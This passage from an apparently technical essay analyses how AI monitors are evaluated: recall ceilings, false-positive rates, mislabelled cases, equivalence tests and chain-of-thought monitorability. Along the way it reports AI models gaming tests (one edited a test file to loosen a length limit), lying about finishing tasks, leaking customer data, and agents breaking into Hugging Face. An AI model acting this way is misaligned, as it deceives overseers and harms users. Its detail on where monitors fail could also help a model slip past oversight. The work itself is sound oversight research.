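Khan and colleagues' results partly support this objection. Judges who saw only the debaters' quotes did better than judges who saw both the quotes and the arguments, and judges who saw only the arguments did worse than either group. The judges' accuracy evidently came mostly from the facts in the story, and on balance the arguments reduced it. Extra rounds of debate did not help language-model judges either, although rebuttal is supposed to be one of debate's main strengths.

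Arguments can help a judge with a hard problem even when the judge already has all the facts, by making those facts easier to use. If the text is hidden from the judge, arguments can also supply new facts, and the overall score doesn't separate the two effects.

One reply is that getting the right facts out of an expert is difficult. Consultants had the same stories, quoting tool and transcript word limit as debaters, yet language-model judges scored only 54% with them. In 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to supply that evidence. So the experiment measures something useful for oversight, as long as the judge can verify the quotes. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verification, a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

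A lack of information is also a realistic problem. Someone responsible for an AI agent may have a complete log of its work but no time to read it, and would benefit from a debater who points to the important lines. But a 7,000-token story is a poor stand-in for such a log when the judge is a recent language model, which could read the whole story in seconds.

Elasky and colleagues' results are a better guide for a monitor that already reads the whole transcript, because their judges could see the entire problem and solution. The critic helped by finding things that were hard to notice but easy to check, such as an input on which a program fails. If a strong reader would find the same flaws alone, adding a critic would probably change little, even if debate had worked very well when the judge couldn't see the story.

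## Which signs in recall and false-positive rates show a ceiling?

Papers on monitors usually report recall, a false-positive rate and the number of test cases. Readers can often use these numbers to work out whether a comparison left room for one method to beat another. The calculations below treat test cases as independent unless stated otherwise.

### Few misses

If a monitor's true miss rate is m, its chance of catching all n misbehaving cases in a test is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the miss rate after a perfect score:

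m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a monitor misses none of n cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is roughly 3/n, or about 3% for 100 cases. A monitor that catches 100 out of 100 may therefore still miss 3 in every 100 in use. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 cases without a miss, and lowering it to 0.1% takes almost 3,000.

A monitor that misses one case in 100 and a monitor that misses two could have the same true miss rate. Two misses, as in the opening example, are consistent with true miss rates from 0.2% to 7.0% (an exact 95% interval), and one miss is consistent with rates from 0.03% to 5.4%. The intervals overlap from 0.2% to 5.4%.

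These bounds are too optimistic when cases come in groups. A monitor that misses one step of a transcript will probably miss others in the same transcript. If each group contains g cases and their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, then n cases carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (g − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 steps from ten transcripts are worth about 18 independent cases, and a perfect score allows a miss rate of up to 15%. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, allow for this with a hierarchical bootstrap, which redraws the questions at random, then the answers within each question, and measures how much the score varies.

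Reading the misses can also reveal a ceiling. Guan and colleagues found that nearly all the misses they examined in their tests of harmful actions seemed to come from wrong labels. The exception was a set of tasks with missing information or broken tools, where the target model could lie about having finished. On the other tasks, recall may have been as high as the labels allowed, even where it was below 100%.

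### Few discordant cases

When two monitors score the same misbehaving cases, only the discordant cases, which one monitor gets right and the other wrong, help to rank them. If the monitors are equally good, each discordant case is equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The exact version of McNemar's test uses this fact. If all k discordant cases favour the same monitor, the two-sided p-value is

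p = 2 × (1/2)^k

When all discordant cases fall on one side, five give p = 0.063 and six give p = 0.031, so a comparison needs at least six to reach p < 0.05. With more discordant cases, some can fall on the other side. A split of 9 to 1 is enough with ten cases, and 15 to 5 is enough with twenty.

A new monitor can improve on the baseline's recall only by catching cases that the baseline misses. If the baseline catches 95 of 100, even a perfect monitor would catch only five more, which isn't a significant difference in a two-sided test. Five would be enough in a one-sided test, but that test is legitimate only if the researchers chose the direction before they saw the results.

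If a paper doesn't report the number of discordant cases, it must still be at least the difference between the two miss counts and at most their sum. In the opening example, the number is either one or three, and the p-value is 1 either way.

### Small samples for small gaps

The number of cases needed to detect a difference grows quickly as the difference shrinks. For two monitors with true recalls p₁ and p₂, tested on separate sets of cases, the usual approximation is

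n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of misbehaving cases per monitor, and 7.85 is the constant for an 80% chance of p < 0.05 in a two-sided test. It takes about 290 cases per monitor to distinguish 70% recall from 80%, and about 2,300 to distinguish 98% from 99%.

Recall varies less from sample to sample near 100%, which makes differences between monitors easier to detect, but the gap between monitors usually shrinks faster than this variation. In the equal-spread model, suppose a method adds 0.5 to d′, the separation between a monitor's scores for misbehaving and innocent cases. At a 5% FPR, detecting the gain takes about 100 cases per method if the monitor starts at a d′ of 1.0 and about 600 if it starts at 3.5.

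Testing both monitors on the same cases can greatly reduce the number of cases needed to tell 99% recall from 98%. If the better monitor misses only cases that the other also misses, about 790 shared cases are enough. If their misses are unrelated, sharing the cases makes almost no difference, and the test still needs about 2,300.

### Thresholds that rest on one transcript

With 100 innocent transcripts, the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate (FPR) lies between the two highest innocent scores, so it depends on a single transcript. One false alarm in 100 is consistent with true FPRs from 0.03% to 5.4%.

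In the equal-spread model, a monitor with a d′ of 3 has a recall of 75% at an FPR of exactly 1%, about 33% at 0.03%, and about 92% at 5.4%. Two equally good monitors could therefore get very different recalls because of one or two innocent transcripts. With ten false alarms in 1,000 innocent transcripts, the true FPR is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%, which corresponds to recalls of 66% to 82%. That range is still wider than many gaps that papers report.

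Testing both monitors on the same innocent transcripts solves only part of the problem, because the monitors may score different ones highest.

Tied scores can also make a target FPR unreachable with any single threshold. A monitor that scores transcripts from 0 to 100 may use only a few round numbers. If 12 of 100 innocent transcripts score exactly 20 and none scores higher, the FPR jumps from 0% to 12%, and no threshold gives 1%. A recall reported "at 1% FPR" must then come from interpolating between thresholds or from a threshold with a different FPR.

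### One rate at its limit while the other moves

A recall near 100% doesn't mean that a monitor has reached a ceiling if it also flags many innocent cases. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 1,505 pairs of responses, each with one misbehaving and one innocent response to the same kind of task. The misbehaviour included insecure code, answers biased by a misleading cue, and specification gaming (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored). The monitors answered only yes or no, so their instructions and tendencies determined how readily they raised an alarm.

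Readers with lower miss rates tended to have higher FPRs (correlation −0.54). Of the 22 readers, GPT-5-Mini had the lowest miss rate but the 19th lowest FPR, while GPT-oss-120b had the 19th lowest miss rate and the lowest FPR. A comparison by recall alone would have favoured GPT-5-Mini partly because it flagged more often.

When recall is near its ceiling, it can hide a decline in a monitor's overall accuracy, as it did for DeepSeek-V3 on safety violations. Yang and colleagues asked the model for either a plain verdict or one supported by quotations from the response. Requiring quotations lowered its miss rate from 1% to 0% but raised its false-positive rate from 47% to 69%. If these rates cover all 586 pairs in the category, the model caught at most eight more misbehaving responses and wrongly flagged about 130 more innocent ones. Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.66.

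These are the rates for four readers when the same comparison covers all types of misbehaviour. The d′ values are calculated from these rates using the equal-spread model.

| Reader | Miss rate, plain → evidence | FPR, plain → evidence | d′, plain → evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% → 25% | 32% → 50% | 0.83 → 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% → 13% | 41% → 53% | 1.18 → 1.05 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 15% → 7% | 36% → 58% | 1.39 → 1.27 |
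| Qwen3-14B | 30% → 20% | 39% → 36% | 0.80 → 1.20 |

All four monitors missed less when they had to give evidence. For three of them, d′ fell slightly, so their lower miss rates probably came from a lower threshold for flagging. Yang and colleagues conclude that changing the instructions mainly shifts the balance between misses and false positives and doesn't make a monitor more reliable. That seems right for those three, but Qwen3-14B had fewer misses and fewer false positives, which a change of threshold alone cannot produce.

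Training can have a similar effect. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on question-answering examples of sycophancy and bias, then tested it on safety violations in question answering. Recall rose from 83% to 98%, but FPR rose from 51% to 93%. G-mean² fell from 0.41 to 0.07, so the monitor was close to useless despite its near-perfect recall.

A high false-positive rate may also overstate how much a monitor can improve. On OpenAI's tests of harmful actions, Guan and colleagues found that recall was mostly high and that false positives caused most of the low g-mean² scores. But on two of the tests, monitors often flagged runs that were originally labeled innocent even though the target model had attempted the harmful side task and failed. A better monitor might well flag these runs too, so the researchers removed some of the ambiguous cases.

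### Methods that seem to help weak readers more

Suppose a paper tests a method on two readers at a 5% FPR. The weak reader's recall rises from 50% to 69%, and the strong reader's rises from 93% to 97.5%. Both gain about 0.5 in d′, so compression near the ceiling accounts for the whole difference between their recall gains, which could be mistaken for evidence that the method mainly helps weak readers. The strong reader even gains more by the share of misses removed, with 64% compared with 38%. A claim about which reader benefits more therefore has to specify the measure and explain why it fits the purpose.

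Yang and colleagues' results are ambiguous in the same way. Requiring evidence lowered the miss rate by 11 points for GPT-4o-mini and 8 points for Gemini-2.5-Flash, but it removed 31% of GPT-4o-mini's misses and 53% of Gemini's. False-positive rates also rose by 18 and 22 points respectively, so neither the absolute nor the relative drop in misses shows a real gain in ability.

Ceiling compression cannot explain why a method helps one reader and harms another, as debate did with GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.5 in experiments by Kenton and colleagues.

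When both readers gain, converting the rates to d′ is a useful check, but the result can be very noisy. With 200 separate misbehaving cases for each of the four recalls in the example, the difference between the two readers' gains in d′ has a margin of error of about ±0.5, even ignoring uncertainty in the thresholds. That margin is as large as the gains themselves. The study's data would give no good reason to think the method helped one reader more than the other, but they could not show that it helped both equally.

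### How the choice of measure changes the gap

AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.96 look almost the same, but they can correspond to noticeably different recalls at a low FPR. In the equal-spread model, an AUROC of A implies a d′ of √2 × Φ⁻¹(A). Recall is then Φ(d′ − z), as before, with z = 2.33 for an FPR of 1% and 3.09 for 0.1%:

| AUROC | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 30% | 10% |
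| 0.95 | 50% | 22% |
| 0.96 | 56% | 27% |
| 0.98 | 72% | 43% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 58% |

Raising AUROC from 0.95 to 0.96 adds 6 points of recall at a 1% FPR, and raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 11. Even an AUROC of 0.99 leaves plenty of room for improvement if the monitor is limited to one false alarm per thousand innocent cases. A comparison can therefore appear to be at ceiling in AUROC while still having room for improvement at the threshold that matters in practice.

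The conversion is unreliable when the scores don't fit the model. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scores for misbehaving cases, with that of innocent cases set to 1, and let μ be the distance between the averages. Then

AUROC = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²)) and recall = Φ((μ − z) / σ)

With an AUROC of 0.95, recall at a 1% FPR is 25% if σ is 0.6, 50% if σ is 1, and 70% if σ is 1.67, which is roughly the value for the baggage screeners. Differences in spread can therefore affect recall far more than a difference of 0.01 in AUROC.

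For the two monitors in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, the equal-spread model uses AUROC to predict recalls of 71% and 73% at a 5% FPR. Their actual recalls were only 38% and 50%. Some of the shortfall may have come from thresholds that missed the target FPR, but converting AUROC to recall would clearly have been a poor substitute for measuring recall directly.

Readers who have the rates at several thresholds can test the model by plotting Φ⁻¹(TPR) against Φ⁻¹(FPR), which should give a straight line with a slope of 1 if the model holds. A straight line with another slope means that both sets of scores are normal but have unequal spreads, and the slope is 1/σ. A curve or a sudden jump means that the scores aren't normal, perhaps because a few innocent transcripts get very high scores. In either case, it is safer to use the measured recall at the FPR of interest.

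F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged cases that are misbehaving), has a different weakness. As Guan and colleagues point out, it depends on how common misbehaviour is in the test. A monitor with 99% recall and a 1% FPR has an F1 of 0.99 when half the cases are misbehaving but 0.66 when one in a hundred is. The lower score seems to leave a lot of headroom, even though the monitor's miss rate and FPR are both still 1%.

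### Ceilings built into a metric

A monitor can get a perfect score on some metrics while making many mistakes. OpenAI's process tests, which measure whether a monitor can find a valid solution path in the target model's reasoning, include only questions that the model answered correctly. Wrong answers can't serve as examples without a valid path, because the model may have followed one and made an arithmetic error. Guan and colleagues therefore fix the share of such examples left unflagged at 1 in their calculation. A monitor that always claimed to see a valid path would get a perfect score, so the researchers check their monitors separately on handwritten examples without one.

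The intervention tests, such as those that add hints, have a subtler ceiling. When the target model gives the hinted answer, researchers can't tell whether it would have given that answer without the hint, so they have no label for that case.

Let p₁ be the share of runs with the hint that end in the hinted answer, and p₀ the share of runs without it that do. At least a share

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

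of the hinted answers in the runs with the hint must be due to the hint. Guan and colleagues ask a monitor to flag at least this share. If F is the share that it does flag, then

minimal-criterion recall = F/R when F is below R, and 1 otherwise

Their example is a multiple-choice question with four options. Without a hint, the target model guesses, so in 25 of 100 runs it picks the option that the hint would name. With the hint, it follows the hint in 80 runs and guesses in the other 20, picking the hinted option by chance in five of them. It therefore gives the hinted answer in 85 runs, so R is (85 − 25)/85, or 71%. In fact, the model followed the hint in 80 of those 85 runs, or 94%.

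A monitor that flags 71% of the hinted answers and one that flags 94% both score 1, even though the first has missed at least 20 of the 80 answers in which the model followed the hint. The target is lenient because a stricter one could penalise a monitor for rightly ignoring answers that matched the hint by chance. But this leniency also means the metric can't rank monitors that flag more than the minimum.

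The ceiling is lowest when the hint has little effect. Suppose the target model gives the hinted answer in 30% of runs without the hint and 31% with it. R is then 1/31, so a monitor gets full marks for recall if it flags one hinted answer in 31. A monitor that flags one case in 31 at random would achieve this on average. It would also leave 30 of 31 negative cases unflagged, so its g-mean² would be about 0.97. The filter that Guan and colleagues released in April 2026 should remove most questions like this. Without a filter like it, the average score would mean very little.

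The problem disappears as p₀ approaches zero, because R then approaches 1 and the metric becomes ordinary recall. Guan and colleagues recommend tasks on which the target model rarely gives the target answer without the hint, such as open-ended questions instead of multiple-choice ones.

Other papers now use the same metric, including *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026). The capped score in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* has the same ceiling. The all-messages monitor scored 100% on the legal and preference tasks throughout, but it may have flagged a smaller share of the answers at eight passes than at four, as long as the share stayed above R.

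Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, show how to recover some of the hidden information. They define causal recall as the share of hint-caused answers that the monitor flags, where an answer counts as hint-caused if the model would not have given it without the hint. They prove that minimal-criterion recall is only an upper bound on causal recall, and they derive a matching lower bound:

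max(0, (F + R − 1)/R) ≤ causal recall ≤ min(1, F/R)

The multiple-choice example illustrates both bounds. Of the 85 hinted answers, at least 60 are hint-caused, and in the most ambiguous case the other 25 are not. A monitor that flags 71% of the 85 answers flags 60. If all 60 flagged answers are hint-caused, its causal recall is 100%. If 25 of them are not, it catches only 35 of the 60 hint-caused answers, for a recall of 58%. For a monitor that flags 94%, or 80 answers, the lower bound is 55 of 60, or 92%. The upper bound is 100% for both monitors, so only their lower bounds differ.

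The two bounds can move in opposite directions. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B to write reasoning that is easier to monitor, then tested it on logic puzzles that included a suggested answer, with GPT-OSS-120B as the reader. The score based on the upper bound, multiplied by the share of innocent cases left unflagged, rose by 12.45 points, while the same score with the lower bound fell by 6.22 points.

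This can happen when the hint has less influence after training. If the monitor flags half of the hinted answers both before and after training, but R falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the upper bound rises from 63% to 71% and the lower bound falls from 38% to 29%. Fu and colleagues therefore treat a rise in their scores as an improvement in measured monitorability, not as proof that causal recall has increased.

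The lower bound is zero whenever F is at or below 1 − R. For the monitor that flags one in 31 hinted answers, the bounds are 0 and 1, so the data are consistent with any value of causal recall.

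## What can be concluded when two methods tie?

Suppose that a research team lets a monitor read the target model's chain of thought as well as its actions, and recall stays at 96%. The team might conclude that the chain of thought adds nothing. But at least six explanations fit the result, and more than one can be true:

| Explanation | What else should then be true |
|---|---|
| Ceiling | The two monitors score differently on harder cases |
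| Real equality | They score alike on harder cases too |
| Too little data | The margin of error around the difference is wide |
| Label errors | Many of the "missed" cases turn out to be innocent |
| Missing information | Nobody can do better with the same records, however skilled |
| Poorly tuned new method | Its score rises with better instructions or training |

A tie at 80% can still be a ceiling effect, because wrong labels or missing information can make 80% the highest attainable score.

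### Cases with the wrong label

Suppose a test has 1,000 cases labelled as misbehaving, but 30 of them are innocent. Monitor A misses 1% of the 970 real cases, or about 10, and monitor B misses 3%, or about 29. If both monitors correctly leave the 30 innocent cases unflagged, the test counts those as misses too, giving totals of about 40 for A and 59 for B. B misses three times as many real cases as A, but the test results show only about one and a half times as many misses.

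An error rate of 3% is not unusual. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), which introduces a test for models that write code, cites an estimate by Northcutt and colleagues that on average at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten widely used test sets. On a test of 100 cases with the same error rate, A would appear to miss about four and B about six, and most readers would call that a tie.

The size of the error depends on how a paper expresses the comparison. B's recall is really 2 points lower than A's, and the test shows 1.9 points, so the difference is only slightly understated. But the share of B's misses that A avoids falls from 67% to 33%. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports a similar pattern in simulations of medical tests checked against an imperfect reference. Differences in accuracy between two tests were usually only slightly biased, while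 odds ratios were biased much more.

Label errors also have little effect on a paired significance test if both monitors treat the mislabelled cases alike, because the test counts only the cases on which the monitors disagree. In the example, if the two monitors' real misses are unrelated, those disagreements split about 29 to 10 in A's favour, which gives p = 0.003.

In the same simulations, even the difference between the two tests was strongly biased in one situation, when one test tended to make the same mistakes as the reference and the other did not. Evaluations of monitors are exposed to this problem because language models often write the labels, as Claude Haiku 5.5 did for Hollinsworth and colleagues. Suppose B's reader makes the same mistake as the labelling model and flags all 30 innocent cases. B then shows 29 misses to A's 40, so the worse monitor scores better. *Do Large Language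 Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that Northcutt and colleagues found that label errors can lead people to choose the worse model.

If researchers know the share e of "misbehaving" labels that are wrong, they can correct for it, because

measured recall = (1 − e) × TPR + e × FPR

and they can solve this for the true TPR. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* compares corrections of this type for medical tests. They require known error rates for the reference, and they assume that the test and the reference make their mistakes independently.

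Near the ceiling, such a correction is very sensitive to the label error rate. If someone checks 100 labels by hand and finds three wrong, the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%. A's 40 apparent misses would correspond to a real miss rate of 3.4% if the label error rate were 0.6%, and to no real misses if it were 4%.

Label errors matter more as monitors improve, because real misses become rarer while mislabelled cases remain. In the example, mislabelled cases make up half of B's apparent misses and three quarters of A's. In image recognition, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that for the five most accurate models on one benchmark, 42% to 48% of errors were on images flagged as mislabelled. The share may be even higher in OpenAI's tests of harmful actions, where nearly all the misses that Guan and colleagues examined looked mislabelled.

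Strong models can help find wrong labels. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) ranks test items for human review by how clearly capable models reject the reference answer. Strong monitors, though, flag neither well-hidden sabotage nor innocent runs mislabelled as sabotage, so someone has to read the case to tell which it is. If a team deleted every case its best monitors missed, it would remove the hardest real misbehaviour and create a new ceiling effect.

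### The "impossible" coding tasks

One of OpenAI's tests shows how a reasonable labelling rule can produce wrong labels. The target model has to write a program under a limit on length or running time that is supposed to be impossible to meet. If the program passes every check anyway, the test labels the model as having cheated. OpenAI sets the length limit by dividing the length of a reference solution by a random factor between 5 and 15. This assumes that the reference solution is close to the shortest possible, but people usually write programs to be readable rather than short.

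In August 2026, independent researchers rebuilt these tasks from OpenAI's published instructions and ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash on each one five times. One task had a limit of 96 characters and a reference solution of 1,317, and the model wrote a valid program of 93. OpenAI's rule counts this honest solution as cheating, so a monitor that correctly labels it honest gets lower recall.

There were four versions of the test. The stricter versions had tighter limits and told the model not to change the checks:

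| Version | Runs | Runs that passed every check |
|---|---|---|
| Length limit | 250 | 24 |
| Length limit, strict | 250 | 10 |
| Time limit | 125 | 24 |
| Time limit, strict | 125 | 14 |

One of the researchers read all the passing runs. In the strict version with a time limit, all 14 were genuine solutions, so every "cheating" label was wrong, and a perfect monitor would have had a recall of zero against those labels.

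Tighter limits caused a different problem. In one case the limit was 20 characters, and the model decided this must be a typo, raised the limit in the test file to 2,000 and solved the task within that. The researchers leaned towards calling this cheating but did not think it was clear-cut. When they counted as cheating only the runs in which the model had no good justification, the same monitor's score on the same transcripts rose by about 17 percentage points on both length tests.

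These figures come from one target model and a few dozen passing runs sorted by one person, so they are a poor estimate of how many labels are wrong for other models. But they show that a tie on such a test can hide a real difference. The monitor that understands programs better will leave more of the honest solutions unflagged, and it will be marked wrong for each one because the labels are incorrect.

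### Records that do not contain the answer

Two monitors can also tie because the record lacks the evidence that either would need. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, a preprint by a single author, turns this into a limit on balanced accuracy. Let P₁ be the probability distribution of records from misbehaving runs and P₀ that of records from innocent runs. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₁ and P₀ give to any one set of records. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Then

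balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV

To prove this, let B be the set of records that a monitor flags. Its recall is P₁(B) and its FPR is P₀(B), so its balanced accuracy is ½ + ½(P₁(B) − P₀(B)). By definition, P₁(B) − P₀(B) cannot exceed TV. If TV is 0.8, no monitor of these records can exceed 90% balanced accuracy. Two monitors that score 90% have therefore both reached the limit, although they seem to have 10 points of headroom.

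Xu tested nine language models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, as monitors of an assistant that serves many customers. The assistant tells a customer a stored personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the monitor must decide whether the detail came from another customer's data. When the leaked address looks like any other address, TV is 0, so the best any monitor could score is 50%. All nine models scored close to 50% on such cases.

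In other cases, the leaked detail was of the wrong kind, such as a blood type in place of a delivery address. When every leak was like this, TV was 1, and a 20-line program that checked each value against a list for its field scored 100%. The language models averaged 60.9%, and the best scored 70%.

A low score can therefore mean that the evidence is absent or that the monitor wasted it. Xu separates these cases by splitting a monitor's shortfall from 100% into three parts. Let BA be its balanced accuracy, and let TV_H be the largest difference between the two kinds of record that a monitor with a given stock of knowledge could detect. Then

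1 − BA = (½ − ½TV) + ½(TV − TV_H) + (½ + ½TV_H − BA)

The terms on the right are the part of the shortfall that no monitor can avoid, the part due to missing knowledge, and the part due to evidence that the monitor could have used but did not. In the blood-type cases, the whole shortfall of 39.1 points was due to unused evidence, since any language model can recognize an address. In a control experiment, the leaked value was always the same ordinary address. TV was again 1, but only someone who knew which address to look for could use this. The models averaged 49.8%, and the whole shortfall was due to missing knowledge.

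The bound follows from ordinary probability theory and holds for any monitor, but the 60.9% is a much weaker result. The exchanges were short and artificial, most of the models are now old, and the score depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. Nobody knows the TV of real agent transcripts, so a researcher cannot look up the highest score two tied monitors could have reached.

Xu also reports a mistake that supports the earlier point about labels. In the first version of the test, the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could guess the label without understanding the case. Two language models had checked all 40 kinds of exchange and found no such clues. Repairing the test overturned three of the preprint's findings.

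### Extra evidence that goes unused

A new method can give a monitor decisive evidence and still score no better than the baseline if the monitor does not use it correctly. In Xu's experiments, six models received the customer's correct stored value, which is enough to decide every case because any other value must be a leak. They averaged only 68.2%, and one scored 49%. When the instructions also told them to compare the stored value with the one they were checking, all six scored 100%. Anyone who had tested only the model that scored 49%, without the comparison instruction, would have concluded that access to the stored value did not help.

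The same happened with less direct evidence. The monitor saw the result of running the same request again with another customer's data changed. All nine models together averaged 65.8% with the second run alone and 90.0% when also given a rule for comparing the runs. They averaged 50.4% when asked to imagine the second run instead of seeing it.

Tuning can favour either method in a comparison. Researchers who propose a method usually have more reason to improve it than to improve the baseline, while researchers who test someone else's method may try only its simplest version. Probes are particularly sensitive to tuning, as Hollinsworth and colleagues found when they varied the question and the probe's design. If a strong text reader ties with the first linear probe someone tried, we can conclude little about what the activations contain.

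### How to show that two methods are equivalent

Failing to find a difference between two methods does not show that they are equal, because a small test can miss a real difference. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) describes the standard way to test for equivalence. Before the experiment, researchers choose a margin δ, below which a difference would not matter in practice. They then test whether the data reject the hypothesis that the methods differ by at least δ. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each direction. This gives the same result as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and δ.

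Suppose that two monitors score the same 200 misbehaving cases. Monitor A alone is right on four, monitor B alone is right on three, and they agree on the other 193. A's recall is higher by 1/200, or 0.5 points. With b and c as the two counts of discordant cases and n as the number of cases, the standard error of the difference is

√((b + c)/n² − (b − c)²/n³)

which is 1.32 points here. The 90% interval is 0.5 ± 1.645 × 1.32, or about −1.7 to 2.7 points. This lies inside a margin of 5 points, so the monitors are equivalent by that standard. With a margin of 2 points, the test would leave the question open.

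McNemar's test gives p = 1 for these data. It would also give p = 1 if the monitors had scored only 20 cases and disagreed on one of them, but the interval would then run from −3 to 13 points. So p = 1 can occur both when there is good evidence that the monitors are nearly equal and when there is almost no evidence.

The formula is approximate and fails when there are no discordant cases, because the interval then has zero width. If none of 200 cases are discordant, the long-run rate of discordant cases could still be as high as about 1.5%.

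Few claims of equality meet this standard, at least in one neighbouring field. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 claims that a language model performs as well after compression, which stores its numbers less precisely, and found none with a numerical margin set in advance. Singh notes that the number of cases an equivalence test needs depends on how often the two methods disagree, not on how hard the cases are. If the methods are truly equal and disagree on 3.5% of cases, as in the example, the test needs about 120 cases for an 80% chance of confirming equivalence with a margin of 5 points, and about 750 with a margin of 2 points.

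The number of training runs also matters for monitors that researchers have to train. Knopov and Shvai reanalysed a comparison of two training methods, each run twice, whose AUROCs were within 0.006 of each other. The test did not confirm that the methods were equivalent to within 0.01, but with so few runs it had only about a 3% chance of doing so. Even if the methods were exactly equal, it would have needed 12 runs of each for an 80% chance.

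### What the margin hides near a ceiling

A 5-point equivalence margin is lenient when the baseline misses very little. Recalls of 96.8% and 99.1% would count as equivalent, although the better monitor misses less than a third as many cases. If the baseline's true recall is 97%, no monitor can beat it by more than 3 points, so half of the equivalence claim, that the other monitor is not more than 5 points better, is true before anyone runs the experiment.

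*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) applies an equivalence test to eight models whose scores were at a ceiling. It compares all 28 pairs on 62 questions, with a margin of 5 points and further checks at 3 and 7. A positive result supports the claim that the models behave alike on those questions. It is not evidence that they are equally capable, because a more capable model could not have scored higher. For monitors, a margin in d′ or in the share of misses would be harder to meet, though both measures are noisy when misses are rare.

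Equivalence also holds only for the cases in the test. Knopov and Shvai write the average difference between methods A and B on a test set T as

Δ(T) = Δ + d_A(T) − d_B(T)

Here Δ is the difference between the methods across all the cases the test is meant to represent, and the other terms are the advantages this test set happens to give each method. Repeating the experiment on the same cases does not shrink those terms. If the cases are a random sample from a larger collection, researchers can estimate how much a new sample would change the result. But if the collection is unlike real use, for instance because all its misbehaviour is obvious, researchers can discover that only by testing on other collections.

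On the two validation sets in Aletheia's Quest, EleutherAI's text-only method beat the simple judge by only 0.005 AUROC on Iris but by a wide margin on Notus. With enough transcripts like those in Iris, an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 would have found the two methods equivalent, which would have been correct for Iris but badly wrong for Notus.

Drug trials raise a similar problem. According to the FDA's guidance *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), showing that a new drug is no worse than an established one is evidence that the new drug works only if the trial could have told effective treatments from ineffective ones. If the patients would have recovered anyway, the new drug, the old drug and a sugar pill would all tie. Likewise, two monitors may tie because almost any monitor would catch the cases in the test. The tie is more informative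 if a monitor known to be weak scored clearly lower on the same cases.

### Same score, different misses

Methods with identical scores can still make different mistakes. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between an original language model and a compressed version. The two models had exactly the same accuracy in 145 of these comparisons, but in 128 of those they were right on different questions. In a separate experiment, two compression methods scored 0.58 points apart on 1,000 mathematics questions and disagreed on almost 18% of them.

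For monitors, this can make a tied method worth keeping. Suppose both monitors in the 200-case example also miss the same three cases. A then misses six and B seven, but a system that raises an alarm when either monitor does would miss only three. That system also raises more false alarms, so it should be compared with A alone at a threshold low enough to produce as many. If A still misses more than three cases, B contributes something that the tied scores did not show.

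### Does a tie justify dropping the extra method?

One argument for dropping the second method is that people have to spend time checking its false alarms. Suppose a company monitors a million agent runs a month, of which 100 involve misbehaviour. A second method that raises recall by 0.5 points catches one more of those 100 runs every two months. If it also flags another 0.1% of innocent runs, people have about 1,000 more alarms to check each month, which takes around 170 hours at ten minutes each. The company might catch more misbehaviour by spending that time elsewhere.

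Another argument is that a monitor doesn't need an agent's reasoning if the agent's actions alone show whether it did harm. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, has become a test case for this view. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security evaluation. Chris Potts, a linguist at Stanford University, has argued that chain-of-thought monitors would have added only redundant and imprecise signals to those available from monitoring the computer infrastructure. OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. Both could be right, since a monitor can catch an attack that another safeguard would also have caught.

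To keep the chain of thought readable and honest, developers may have to avoid some training methods and give up more efficient designs in which the model reasons internally. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, accept that these efforts are justified only if reading the chain of thought improves on monitoring actions alone. They want developers to report this improvement, which they call uplift. If uplift shrinks, they argue, either the chain of thought has become too poor to help or action-only methods have improved, and in both cases developers should reconsider how much they prioritize preserving the chain of thought.

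This rule is sensible but incomplete, because uplift can also shrink when the test becomes too easy. A developer that kept the same scenarios and switched to a stronger reader every year could report a steady decline in uplift while the chain of thought remained just as useful on hard cases. Davies and Bearman also ask for separate action-only, chain-of-thought-only and full-context results, with the gains broken down by threat scenario. These results would partly guard against the problem by showing whether uplift had vanished only in scenarios where action-only monitors already caught nearly everything.

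The right response to a decline also depends on its cause. Better action-only monitoring is a reason to spend less on the chain of thought, but a deteriorating chain of thought may be a reason to spend more on repairing it. Deterioration is plausible. Besides OpenAI's findings for GPT-6 Astra, Davies and Bearman cite similar concerns from Anthropic about its most powerful models and from Google DeepMind, which called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models.

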